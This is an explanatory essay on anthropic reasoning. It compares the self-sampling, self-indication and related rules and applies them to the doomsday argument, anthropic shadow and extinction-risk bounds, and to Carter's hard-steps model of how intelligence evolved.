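The result under FNC depends on how distinctive the reader's memories are. Let ε be the chance that a surviving lineage contains someone with exactly those memories. With one lineage, the ratio for mild against severe danger is 0.9ε to 0.01ε, or 90 to 1 whatever ε is. With a million lineages, the chance that such a person exists somewhere is 1 − (1 − 0.9ε)^1,000,000 if the danger was mild and 1 − (1 − 0.01ε)^1,000,000 if it was severe.

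| ε | Such a person exists, mild danger | Such a person exists, severe danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 90 |
| One in a million | 0.593 | 0.00995 | 60 |
| One in ten thousand | almost 1 | 0.632 | 1.6 |
| One in a thousand | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1.0 |

For anyone with a normal set of memories, ε is far below one in a billion, so FNC gives the same answer as SIA. It approaches the SSA answer only if the memories are so sparse, or the lineages so numerous, that somebody was almost certain to have those memories.

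### When the choice of rule makes no difference

Most scientists never have to choose between these rules. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom traces the paradoxes of self-sampling to cases where the hypotheses differ in how many observers exist. Suppose instead that n is the same in every world and that the evidence is a fact about the world, such as the age of a rock. Then k is n in worlds that fit the evidence and zero in the rest. SSA gives each world that fits a weight of P(w), and SIA gives it n × P(w). The constant n cancels, so both rules reduce to ordinary conditioning. FNC does too, provided that the hypotheses don't affect how probable your private memories are.

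Evidence about who or where you are can matter even when the number of observers is fixed. In another of Bostrom's examples, there are three people in three rooms. On one theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard, while on a second theory, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You find that you have a black beard. "Somebody here has a black beard" is true on both theories, so it gives a likelihood ratio of 1. But two thirds of the people have your evidence on the first theory and one third on the second, so SSA favours the first by 2 to 1. SIA gives the same ratio, and so does FNC if your memories are distinctive.

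### The doomsday argument

In the doomsday argument, which John Leslie developed and credited to Carter, the unknown is the number of observers. The reasoning is easiest to see with urns. A small urn holds 100 balls, numbered 1 to 100, and a large urn holds 100,000, numbered 1 to 100,000. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, draws a ball at random and gets number 60. The chance of drawing 60 was 1/100 from the small urn and 1/100,000 from the large one, so the odds are now 1,000 to 1 in favour of the small urn.

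Each ball can stand for a billion people. You are roughly the 60 billionth human to be born. In Neal's version of the argument, two outcomes are equally likely beforehand: humanity dies out after 100 billion births, or it colonises the galaxy and reaches 100 trillion. If you reason as though you were a random draw from all N humans who will ever live, your birth rank has probability 1/N. The probability that humanity colonises the galaxy then falls from one half to about 0.001. Someone who had been 99% sure of colonisation would drop to 9%.

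SIA cancels this shift. The larger population starts with a thousandfold advantage because it contains a thousand times as many observers, and your early birth rank then removes that advantage. This is like tipping both urns onto a table and drawing one ball from the heap. Most of the balls came from the large urn, but each urn held one ball numbered 60, so a 60 is equally likely to have come from either. FNC reaches the same result in one step. Somebody with your memories, including your knowledge of your birth rank, can exist if there are at least 60 billion births, and the chance that such a person exists doesn't depend on how many people come later.

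So the same priors and birth rank yield odds of 1,000 to 1 or 1 to 1, depending only on the rule. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that any such effect depends greatly on the assumptions behind it, and distinguishes being an observer from being picked as one. For example, a warden tosses a fair coin. On heads he locks up one prisoner, in cell 1. On tails he locks up three, in cells 1, 2 and 3. If an inspector draws a name at random from the register and it belongs to the prisoner in cell 1, the probability of heads is three quarters, because that result was certain on heads but had a one in three chance on tails. If the inspector had planned all along to visit cell 1, finding somebody there leaves the probability at one half.

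The prisoner in cell 1 knows her cell number, but nobody drew her name. If she follows SSA with the prisoners as her reference class, she reasons as though somebody had, and concludes that heads is 75% likely. Defenders of the rule do not think this requires a real lottery. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) compare this reasoning to that of a game-show contestant who gives each of three doors a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize without supposing that anyone placed it at random. They say sampling expresses only ignorance about which observer's data one will turn out to have. But a prisoner who has always known her cell number never had that ignorance, and they admit that it is strange to imagine not yet knowing one's own memories.

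### Whom to count

The standard objection to SSA is that its results depend on the reference class and nothing determines what that class should be. In the example of the million lineages, the result changes if the people who wrote the notes also count as observers. Suppose that each lineage had as many members before the danger as a surviving lineage has after it. The share of all observers who live after the danger is then 0.9/1.9, or 47%, if the danger was mild, and 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, if it was severe. Finding that you live after the danger now favours a mild danger by 48 to 1, instead of 1 to 1. With ten times as many ancestors, the ratio would be 83 to 1, close to the SIA result.

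Neal gives examples that are harder to accept. The people of a small Himalayan village learn that theirs is the highest settlement in the world, but they don't know whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. By the logic of the doomsday argument, they should favour a few million by about a thousand to one, because being among the hundred highest people alive would be less of a coincidence in a smaller population. Neal also asks whether great apes belong to the reference class. If their inclusion depends on their intelligence, research into whether apes can learn language would affect our estimate of the chance that humanity will colonise the galaxy.

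Bostrom replies that choosing a reference class is like choosing a prior, about which reasonable people can differ within limits. The class cannot consist only of people whose experiences are indistinguishable from yours. In the three-rooms case, everybody in such a class would have a black beard on either theory, so your own beard would not be evidence for either one. The class also cannot include every observer-moment, unless one is willing to accept conclusions like that of the doomsday argument. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a decision about who counts as human expresses at most an ethical judgement. He seems right. Two people who agree on every fact about apes could still draw the boundary differently, and it is odd that this should lead them to expect different futures.

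Brewer and colleagues try to dissolve the problem. Their rule, full indexical conditioning, takes as evidence that a particular person, Alice, exists and that she is the one selected:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

Suppose Alice is Welsh and wants to compare the populations of Wales and the United States. If each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of being Alice, she exists with probability ε times the population of Wales. If she exists, the chance of selecting her is 1 divided by the combined population of the two countries. Multiplying these gives the probability that she exists and is selected, which is proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population, so her evidence favours a larger share.

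Selecting Alice from the United Kingdom and North America combined changes the denominator and so seems to change the conclusion. Brewer and colleagues reply that it also changes the quantity in question, which is now the Welsh share of a larger population. That share equals the British share of the larger population multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, and Alice's evidence favours high values of both. They conclude that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as the class includes everyone the question is about.

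This works if the shares are independent beforehand, but often they are not. Suppose we know that 100 billion members of extinct human species lived before *Homo sapiens*. Adding them to the reference class changes the totals in the doomsday argument to 200 billion and 100.1 trillion, and the odds drop from 1,000 to 1 to about 500 to 1. Brewer and colleagues say that such dependence is the norm, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

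Their rule does explain why SSA should discard empty worlds. If M observers exist, Alice exists with probability Mε, and the chance of selecting her is 1/M. The product is ε whenever M is at least 1, so selecting her shows only that there was at least one observer. For the lineages, this again gives odds of 90 to 1 if there was one lineage and about 1 to 1 if there were a million. Brewer and colleagues also accept the doomsday argument's factor of 1/N. They accept it in reverse too, so the last human alive should lower the odds she gives to a large past population. They add that, in practice, she would know so much about the past that the adjustment would hardly matter.

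### Crowded worlds

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is that it makes people far too confident in theories with many observers. If two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other implies ten, a philosopher who follows SIA favours the first by a trillion to one. Practically no experiment could change her mind, because the chance of experimental error or fraud would always be greater than one in a trillion. Bostrom calls her the presumptuous philosopher. FNC has the same consequence, since someone with your exact memories is more likely to exist if there are more observers.

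Neal replies that it matters why one theory has more observers. In 1983 L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets like the Earth can form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone is a hundredth of the galaxy and a rival theory allows such planets everywhere. Under SIA, the odds start at 100 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, because it gives the galaxy a hundredth as many observers. If astronomers then discover that the Sun lies in the zone, which was certain on his theory and had one chance in a hundred on the other, the odds return to even. Neal finds the initial preference for the more densely populated galaxy reasonable. But he thinks no clear conclusion follows when the theories differ in the size of the universe, so the most troubling version of the objection remains unanswered.

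The case for SIA looks better in an everyday example. Neal describes a sailor who has a partner in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. On tails he has a child with each woman, and on heads he has only one, with the woman whose city comes first in a guide to ports that he hasn't read. You are his child, and neither you nor your mother knows whether he has another. Your mother had a one in two chance of having a child on heads and was certain to have one on tails, so she should give heads a probability of one third. You know everything she knows, so you should agree. SIA gives the same answer. SSA gives one half if the reference class is the sailor's children, but close to one third if the class also includes many other people.

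Neal considers this equivalent to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and erase her memory of the first waking. The sailor's story avoids the memory loss, but it includes a mother who was there before the toss and could work out her own chances in advance. Like the bystander at the firing squad, she is an outside observer whose calculation you can use. Cosmology has no such earlier observer, so the story supports SIA less strongly in cosmology than in family life.

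FNC has a different problem in a very large universe. As Bostrom points out, if the universe is large and random enough, every possible observation almost certainly occurs somewhere, if only in a brain formed by chance in a cloud of gas. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In such a universe, someone would almost certainly make that measurement even if the true temperature were 3.1 kelvin. "Someone observes 2.7 kelvin" therefore has a probability of about 1 on both hypotheses and cannot favour either. SSA avoids this problem because a far larger share of observers will measure 2.7 kelvin if that is the true temperature.

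Neal answers that the universe would have to be enormous before anyone else was likely to share all your memories. If each of the brain's hundred billion or so neurons stored only one bit, the number of possible sets of memories would have about 30 billion digits. By a generous count, the observable universe could hold about 10⁴² observers over its history, a number with 43 digits. This is a good answer for a finite universe of ordinary size, but Neal concedes that an infinite one would require further argument. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik also finds that the method works well in small finite cases but runs into problems in a sufficiently large multiverse.

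### The outside observer test

Since every rule has a serious drawback, it helps to know when none is needed. It is not always obvious whether a skew in the evidence comes from the instrument or from the need for someone to be there to observe it. One way to tell is to imagine an outside observer who has the same access to the evidence as the actual observers but would exist whatever the outcome. If she would see the same skew, ordinary conditioning on the selection rule is enough to explain it, without any premise about one's own existence.

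A geologist from another planet who landed on Earth today would find as few small, old craters as we do, because erosion has removed the others. If she studied only living lineages, she would see only those that survived. Her existence doesn't depend on the erosion or on the dangers the lineages faced, so neither case requires SSA or SIA.

Suppose that only one lineage faced the danger. The geologist might land and find it extinct, but no descendant could. The descendants' evidence is therefore skewed in a way hers is not, and to decide what their survival shows, they must decide how to treat their own existence. The doomsday argument is a similar case. If the geologist learns that some human was the 60 billionth to be born, she can infer that there were at least 60 billion births, but this doesn't shift the odds a thousandfold towards early extinction. It would do so only if she had picked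 that human at random from everyone who will ever live.

Burock holds that reasoning about observers needs no special method. If so, anyone who gives observers a special role has to explain what makes them special. Brewer and colleagues similarly note that we can reason from a particular rock to rocks in general without asking whether rocks are conscious. Both points support the test of replacing the observer with a rock. If the inference still works equally well, it doesn't depend on anyone's existence.

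The test is only a working aid. Its result depends on how much access we give the outside observer, and people may disagree about that. It also applies to one skew at a time, while a single trait may be subject to both kinds of filter. For example, every adult has a heart that works at least tolerably well. A visiting doctor would notice this too, because babies whose hearts fail to form die early. This is a viability filter, meaning that organisms whose development went wrong die or fail to reproduce. But a creature able to wonder about hearts may also need some way of supplying blood to a large brain. If so, planets where nothing of the sort evolved have no inhabitants to notice the lack, though the doctor could visit those planets and see how common they are. Infant deaths are enough to explain why she meets no adult on Earth without a working heart, but she can't learn from them how often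 hearts evolve.

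## Do catastrophes that would have left no observers bias the historical record?

No human could discover that all life on Earth had died out long ago, though a geologist from another planet could. Rocks preserve traces of asteroid impacts and enormous eruptions, but everyone who studies them descends from an unbroken line of survivors. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave that name to the part of possible history that our existence prevents us from finding in our past. They argued that this shadow makes risk estimates based on the historical record too low.

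The strongest form of the claim is that a past without extinction is no evidence of safety, because we would have found such a past however dangerous the world was. The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes and then criticises a popular version, which holds that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about how dangerous it was. Even if nuclear war wiped out humanity in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, the argument goes, we would still have been born in one of the others.

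### Ten million years without extinction

Suppose some natural event would certainly kill everyone, and its yearly chance is either one in a million or one in ten million. The two rates start out equally likely. If the yearly chance is r, the probability of surviving t years is (1 − r)^t, which is about e^(−rt) for small r. Over ten million years, the probability of survival is about 0.000045 (e^(−10)) at the higher rate and 0.37 (e^(−1)) at the lower.

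Someone who counts ten million years of survival as evidence will therefore favour the lower rate by about 8,100 to 1, while someone who accepts the strong form of the shadow claim will still think the two rates equally likely. The chance of extinction in the next million years is 63% at the higher rate and 9.5% at the lower, so the first person puts it at about 9.5% and the second at 36%.

Only an extreme prior would outweigh this much evidence. A person who began 99.9% sure of the higher rate would end up only 11% sure of it.

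### The model behind the claim

The simplest version of the model by Ćirković and colleagues has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. P is the probability that the eruption happens in a given stretch of the past, and Q is the probability that humanity survives it. There are two ways for us to be here today. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity survived, which has probability PQ. Given that we are here, the probability that the eruption happened is

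PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe had probability P = 0.5 of occurring, and humans had probability Q = 0.1 of surviving it. Given that we exist, the probability that it occurred is 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven. "Anthropic Shadow" divides P by this result to get an "overconfidence parameter", here 5.5, and concludes that the actual probability of such an event is 5.5 times our initial estimate. The parameter grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the paper infers that we cannot trust past frequencies at all as a guide to disasters that nobody would survive.

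They then extend the model to N occasions on which a disaster could strike. On each occasion it strikes with probability α, and if it strikes, it is lethal with probability β. The probability that observers survive and find k disasters in their past is

C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters among N occasions. They treat all values of α and β as equally likely beforehand and apply Bayes' theorem.

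This longer formula doesn't support the conclusion they drew from the single eruption. It is the product of a factor that depends only on α and another that depends only on β. The factor for α is the same as for a coin that landed heads k times in N tosses. In their own example, with two disasters on four occasions, the best estimate of α is one half, with no upward correction.

Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect poorly understood hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency we estimate mainly from evidence on Earth. But their main target was a 1983 argument about particle accelerators by the physicists Hut and Rees, who considered whether an accelerator might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Hut and Rees judged the danger negligible because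 cosmic rays produce far more energetic collisions, and the Earth and the Moon have survived these for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival is not evidence of safety, since vacuum decay would have left nobody to notice it.

### When the Earth formed

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for a limit on the rate of such catastrophes that doesn't rely on our own survival. They start with objects whose destruction we could have detected. If another planet in the solar system had collapsed into a black hole, we would still detect its gravitational pull on its neighbours. Astronomers can also see intact planets around other stars, and stars more than ten billion years old. These observations limit the rate of most of the proposed disasters, but not the rate of vacuum decay, because the destruction would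 reach us at the same moment as the light from it.

The date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, is evidence about how often vacuum decay occurs. Let τ be the average time before a catastrophe sterilises a given region of space. The probability that a region is still intact at time t is then e^(−t/τ). If τ were two billion years, a region would be only about 14% as likely to be intact nine billion years after the Big Bang as it was at five billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early, and few would live on one that formed as late as ours.

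Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They rejected any τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and any τ below 1.1 billion years at 99.9%, so a sterilising catastrophe strikes a given place at most about once in a billion years. Their method treats us as a random draw from observers across cosmic history, as the self-sampling assumption does, and that assumption is disputed.

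The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the argument fails for most catastrophes. Asteroids, for example, can destroy only planets that have already formed. If such catastrophes strike at a constant rate, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. Kent is right about asteroids and supernovae, but vacuum decay is an exception because it would also prevent planets from forming afterwards. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier version and rely on the Earth's date only for vacuum decay.

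### The age of our species

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the natural risk of extinction from how long humanity has survived, then tested how far a selection effect could distort the estimate. They assumed a constant natural extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Survival for that long would be about a million times less probable if the yearly chance of extinction were one in 14,000 than if it were negligible, and ten times less probable if the chance were one in 87,000. They conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second figure becomes one in 870,000.

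Researchers have tested for bias by supposing that early humans had to reach some further step, such as language or writing, before anyone could study the record. They then took it as given that humanity reached this step, and asked what humanity's age still showed about the extinction rate.

If the step can happen by chance in any year, the bias is small. Even if the step would normally take far longer than 200,000 years, the cautious bound loosens only from about one in 14,000 to one in 12,000. This is because a high extinction rate leaves little time, so any species that produced observers would usually have done so early. With a typical survival time of a thousand years, for example, the rare species that succeeded would mostly find only about a thousand years of history behind them, far less than the 200,000 or more that we find.

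The bias becomes severe if observers need a fixed length of time to develop. If that time were 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence, and a high extinction rate would still be quite compatible with what we see. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a rigid timetable implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour spread generally in Europe and western Asia, so the timing could evidently vary. This is good evidence against an exact timetable but weaker evidence about how early science could have begun, since none of those early communities developed methods for dating fossils.

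The upper bounds on the human extinction rate are also consistent with the record of other species, whose extinction we could have observed. Fossil estimates for mammals run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a chance of about one in 560,000 a year for each species, which is well within the bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so they don't cover nuclear weapons or other dangers that our ancestors never faced.

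### Thomas's argument against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no correction was necessary. In his main example, each generation on Earth faces an unknown chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known probability Q. Jack belongs to a late generation and finds from the geological record that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations so far. Thomas holds that Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as someone who tosses a coin many times can estimate its bias from the share of heads. He argues for this by gradually changing the coin case into Jack's case.

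He begins with Jacob, who tosses a coin while his dog watches. Each time the coin lands heads, the dog barks with probability 1 − Q. She never barks. Once Jacob has counted h heads, the probability of her silence is Q^h whatever the coin's bias, so her silence gives him no further evidence about the bias. Similarly, once we know how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal gives us no further evidence about how often eruptions happen. This premise follows from arithmetic, so it is hard to dispute within the model.

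In the next case, Jill lives on Mars, which faces no such danger, and studies the Earth's record from there. Her case differs from Jacob's because fatal eruptions affect how many people will ever exist. Thomas assumes that ordinary reasoning about chance still applies. If Jill knows who she is and knows that the chance of an eruption is p, then before she looks at the record she should assign probability p to an eruption. She will then estimate P the way Jacob estimates the bias of his coin.

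Finally, Thomas compares Jill with Jack. She could have found the Earth dead, but he could not. They can still share everything they know about the history of both planets, as the bystander and the prisoner could after the firing squad. Jack then has only to learn that he is Jack and not Jill. Thomas's last premise is that, given all they share, Jack was equally likely to be either of them whatever the value of P. Learning which one he is therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so he should agree with Jill.

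One might object that Jack could have known without looking that the Earth had survived, whereas Jill had to find out. Thomas answers that Jack also had to find out that he lived on Earth, since he might have been a Martian.

An example with eleven periods and one eruption shows what happens to the factor of 5.5. With Q at 0.1, as in the original model, we can compare an eruption chance of 1/2 per period with one of 1/11.

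| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| One eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

A coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses would give the same 72 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would lead them to expect. This is why the eruption count favours the higher chance once we take survival as given. But survival is also evidence, and it favours the lower chance more strongly. Thomas describes leaving it out as a form of base-rate neglect, like interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

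He makes the same criticism of both extinction bounds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humanity produced observers, but humanity had to survive long enough to do so, and that survival is evidence of a low extinction rate μ. If we include it, the probability of the full evidence is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species which lasted that long would have produced observers by now. That chance doesn't depend on μ, so the original bound holds even if observers need a fixed 200,000 years. For vacuum decay, counting 13.7 billion years without it gives a τ of at least 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, which is stricter than the 2.5 billion that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained with a longer argument.

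### Which assumptions about observers it needs

The premise about Jill is the most contestable. Thomas points out that it can conflict with a similar principle for people who don't yet know who they are. Someone who knows only that he exists, and then learns that he is Jacob, has learned something more probable in a world of ten people than in a world of a hundred. If fatal eruptions reduce the population, this would be evidence for eruptions. Thomas insists on matching probabilities to known chances only for people who know who they are. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would remove the conflict, because existing at all would be evidence for the larger population by the same factor. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) generally doesn't remove it, and someone who accepts the doomsday argument has a reason to reject Thomas's premise.

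But rejecting it doesn't restore the strong shadow claim. In online comments on Thomas's paper, the economist Philip Trammell considers a world that lasts at most two years, with one observer each year. The chance of extinction after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. Under both SSA and SIA, an observer in the second year should think the higher risk 36% likely, as ordinary conditioning also implies. If a third year is possible, SSA gives 40% and SIA still gives 36%. Trammell attributes the difference to the doomsday argument, which would apply to Jill as much as to Jack.

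The strongest reply to Thomas is based on the number of planets. If a billion planets face the same danger, some will survive at either rate, and their inhabitants will all find a past without extinction. Suppose each of these Earths has a safe neighbour like Mars, every inhabited planet has the same population, and only people alive today belong to the reference class. The odds in favour of the lower rate in the ten-million-year example are then as follows.

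| Rule an Earthling follows | One Earth | A billion Earths |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 8,100 to 1 | 8,100 to 1 |
| SSA, with Earthlings and Martians in the class | 8,100 to 1 | 5,900 to 1 |
| SSA, with only Earthlings in the class | 8,100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The strong claim is true only if there are very many Earths and Jack leaves the Martians out of his reference class. If Jill likewise counts only Martians, she will favour the lower rate by 8,100 to 1, although she and Jack agree about everything that has happened on their two planets. This is a serious objection to a reference class that nobody has given a good reason to adopt. Trammell describes another rule that would produce the shadow. It first picks a time at random and then picks among the worlds where someone is alive at that time, but he doubts that anyone endorses it.

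A defender could still say, as in the dispute over many universes, that Jack didn't pick out his Earth in advance and has learned only that some Earth survived. Thomas's argument shows that Jack would then have to ignore a fact about his own planet that his neighbour could properly use, though this doesn't refute the defence.

### Weaker forms of the claim

Some weaker claims are consistent with Thomas's argument. If an event is possible but has never happened, zero is too low an estimate of its chance. As Trammell says, this is equally true of rain in a place where it has never rained. After a thousand coin tosses without heads, someone who began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely should give the next toss a 1/1,002 chance of heads. The same calculation works for extinction, and the estimate falls as the record without an extinction gets longer.

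Survivors' records are also milder than average, which matters when we know the rate from some other source. Suppose a survey of asteroids allowed astronomers to work out how often large ones should hit the Earth. If they then found fewer giant craters than expected, they shouldn't be too puzzled, because planets with more giant craters are less likely to have observers. They would be using the second row of the eruption table correctly, because they would already know the rate.

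Trammell adds that the Earth's record is poor evidence about other planets. A long history without extinction suggests that Earth is safe, but not that planets in general are, because we could not have found ourselves on a dead one. The strong shadow claim can seem plausible because these two conclusions are easy to confuse.

Survival can also be weak evidence because the record is short. If the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war had been 1% during the Cold War, humanity would have had about a 64% chance of surviving 45 years. Its survival therefore does little to rule out a risk of that size, but it is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 20%, which would have given humanity about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving.

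### Disasters that leave witnesses

Most catastrophes don't kill everyone, and we can learn about these from their traces. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that an asteroid at least one kilometre wide hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, and one at least five kilometres wide about every six million years. The geological record contains 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. We can see these extinctions because they killed off many other species but not our ancestors.

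Smaller disasters can also help us judge whether our survival was luck. By one estimate, eruptions of more than a thousand cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years. If each had been likely to kill everyone, humanity would have had to escape about a dozen times in 200,000 years, and we might expect signs of narrow escapes. Some researchers have argued that the Toba eruption reduced the human population to about a thousand. But archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take this as evidence that humanity was not remarkably lucky to survive.

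Evidence from beyond Earth can help estimate the rate of events that would leave no survivors here. Craters last much longer on the Moon than on Earth, although Ćirković and colleagues note that lunar craters are hard to date and that most of the large ones formed during a period of heavy bombardment about four billion years ago. Astronomers can also count supernovae in other galaxies, where the explosions pose no threat to us. Vacuum decay has no milder version to study and could not be seen approaching from a distance, so almost all the direct evidence about its rate is that it hasn't happened here.

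## What does our own evolution show about how easily intelligence evolves?

Every civilisation that studies its own origins will find that evolution produced it, whether evolution produces intelligence on most planets with life or on hardly any. Intelligence must have evolved here for us to ask about it, much as vacuum decay cannot have happened here because nobody would be left to ask.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined how observation selection affects an argument made by Hans Moravec, David Chalmers and others, that human engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. The argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. They estimated that simulating a billion years' worth of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, when the most powerful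 supercomputer of the time managed about 10¹⁶. Shortcuts might save many orders of magnitude. But if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a vast number, engineers who copied its methods would have to simulate all the failures as well.

### Hard and non-hard intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop intelligent life. Under Hard Intelligence, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does.

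Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the mere fact that we evolved is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. On either hypothesis, everyone in the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each hypothesis by the number of observers like us, which favours Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Like the presumptuous philosopher, a follower of SIA would continue to favour that hypothesis despite almost any other evidence.

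Under SSA, our existence is uninformative only if the universe is big enough to produce observers even on the hard hypothesis. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars. If those were the only stars, and each had one planet with life, the chance of any intelligent life would be about 10⁻⁹⁷⁶ on the hard hypothesis. SSA discards worlds without observers, so it would then favour the non-hard hypothesis almost as strongly as SIA does. Some cosmological theories do describe a universe that is big enough, or even infinite.

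Shulman and Bostrom think the self-indication assumption (SIA) might favour an intermediate difficulty over the easiest possible evolution, with intelligence typically taking a few billion years and appearing on many planets but not all. We live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear. If it usually appeared much sooner, there would be more civilisations but fewer with a history like ours.

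### Carter's coincidence

Carter (1983) based an argument on this late date in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*. He took the Sun's lifetime as about ten billion years and noted that we appeared roughly halfway through it. The time evolution needs to produce intelligence depends on biology and the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar.

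Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. If it takes far less time than the Sun allows, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it takes about as long as the Sun allows, we have to accept a coincidence between unrelated quantities. If it takes far longer, intelligence will never appear on most planets, but where it does, it must appear before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, and probably late in that period. Carter preferred this last possibility because it makes our late arrival unsurprising without a coincidence.

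He dismissed the first possibility because he saw no particular reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Critics have mostly attacked this part of his argument.

### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

Carter proposed that the path to intelligence includes a few hard steps, essential events that would normally take much longer than the planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares this to throwing dice. Getting two sixes in a row is easy in hundreds of throws, but it would be a hard step if there were time for only a dozen.

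Suppose that n hard steps must happen in a fixed order within a window of length T. Once the previous step is complete, step i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time. The probability density for waiting times t₁ to tₙ is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂t₂) × … × λₙe^(−λₙtₙ)

For a hard step, λᵢT is far below 1. If all the steps fit into the window, each exponential is therefore close to 1, and the density is roughly λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ. The waiting times have dropped out, so every way of fitting the steps into the window is about equally probable. Adding up all the ways of finishing by time t gives

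P(finished by t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Dividing the density by this probability at t = T gives the density for the successful planets. The λs cancel, leaving n!/Tⁿ, which is also the density for n points dropped at random on a line of length T and numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces whose lengths all have the same distribution, so each piece has an average length of T/(n + 1).

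With four hard steps in five billion years, each gap has an expected length of one billion years, including the gap between the last step and the end of the window. Making one step a hundred times harder makes success a hundred times rarer, but the step takes no longer in the cases that succeed. The gaps are equal only on average. The shortest of the five has an expected length of 200 million years, and the longest about 2.3 billion.

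Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about the rare successes. In a typical success, the two easy locks take about as long as usual, while the other three take perhaps 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. These times would not show us which lock was hardest. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would seem to take 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

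In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) concluded that life's early appearance on Earth does not show that life begins easily. Using full indexical conditioning, Brewer and colleagues also concluded that an early start does not rule out life being rare.

The same mathematics has worked well in medicine. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), researchers introduced the model in 1953 to describe cancer, which can require several rare mutations in one line of cells. Researchers have since confirmed the power law in the timing of cancer and sometimes use it to infer the number of mutations. But doctors can study many patients, and we know the history of life on only one planet.

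### How many steps there could have been

The time left after the last step has the same expected length as the other gaps, so we can use it to estimate the number of steps. In 1983 Carter thought about half the window remained, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models indicated that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot in only about a billion years. Carter therefore raised his estimate in 2007 to between four and eight, and Watson (2008) gave a best guess of four. These estimates are rough because a single gap can easily be much longer or shorter than average.

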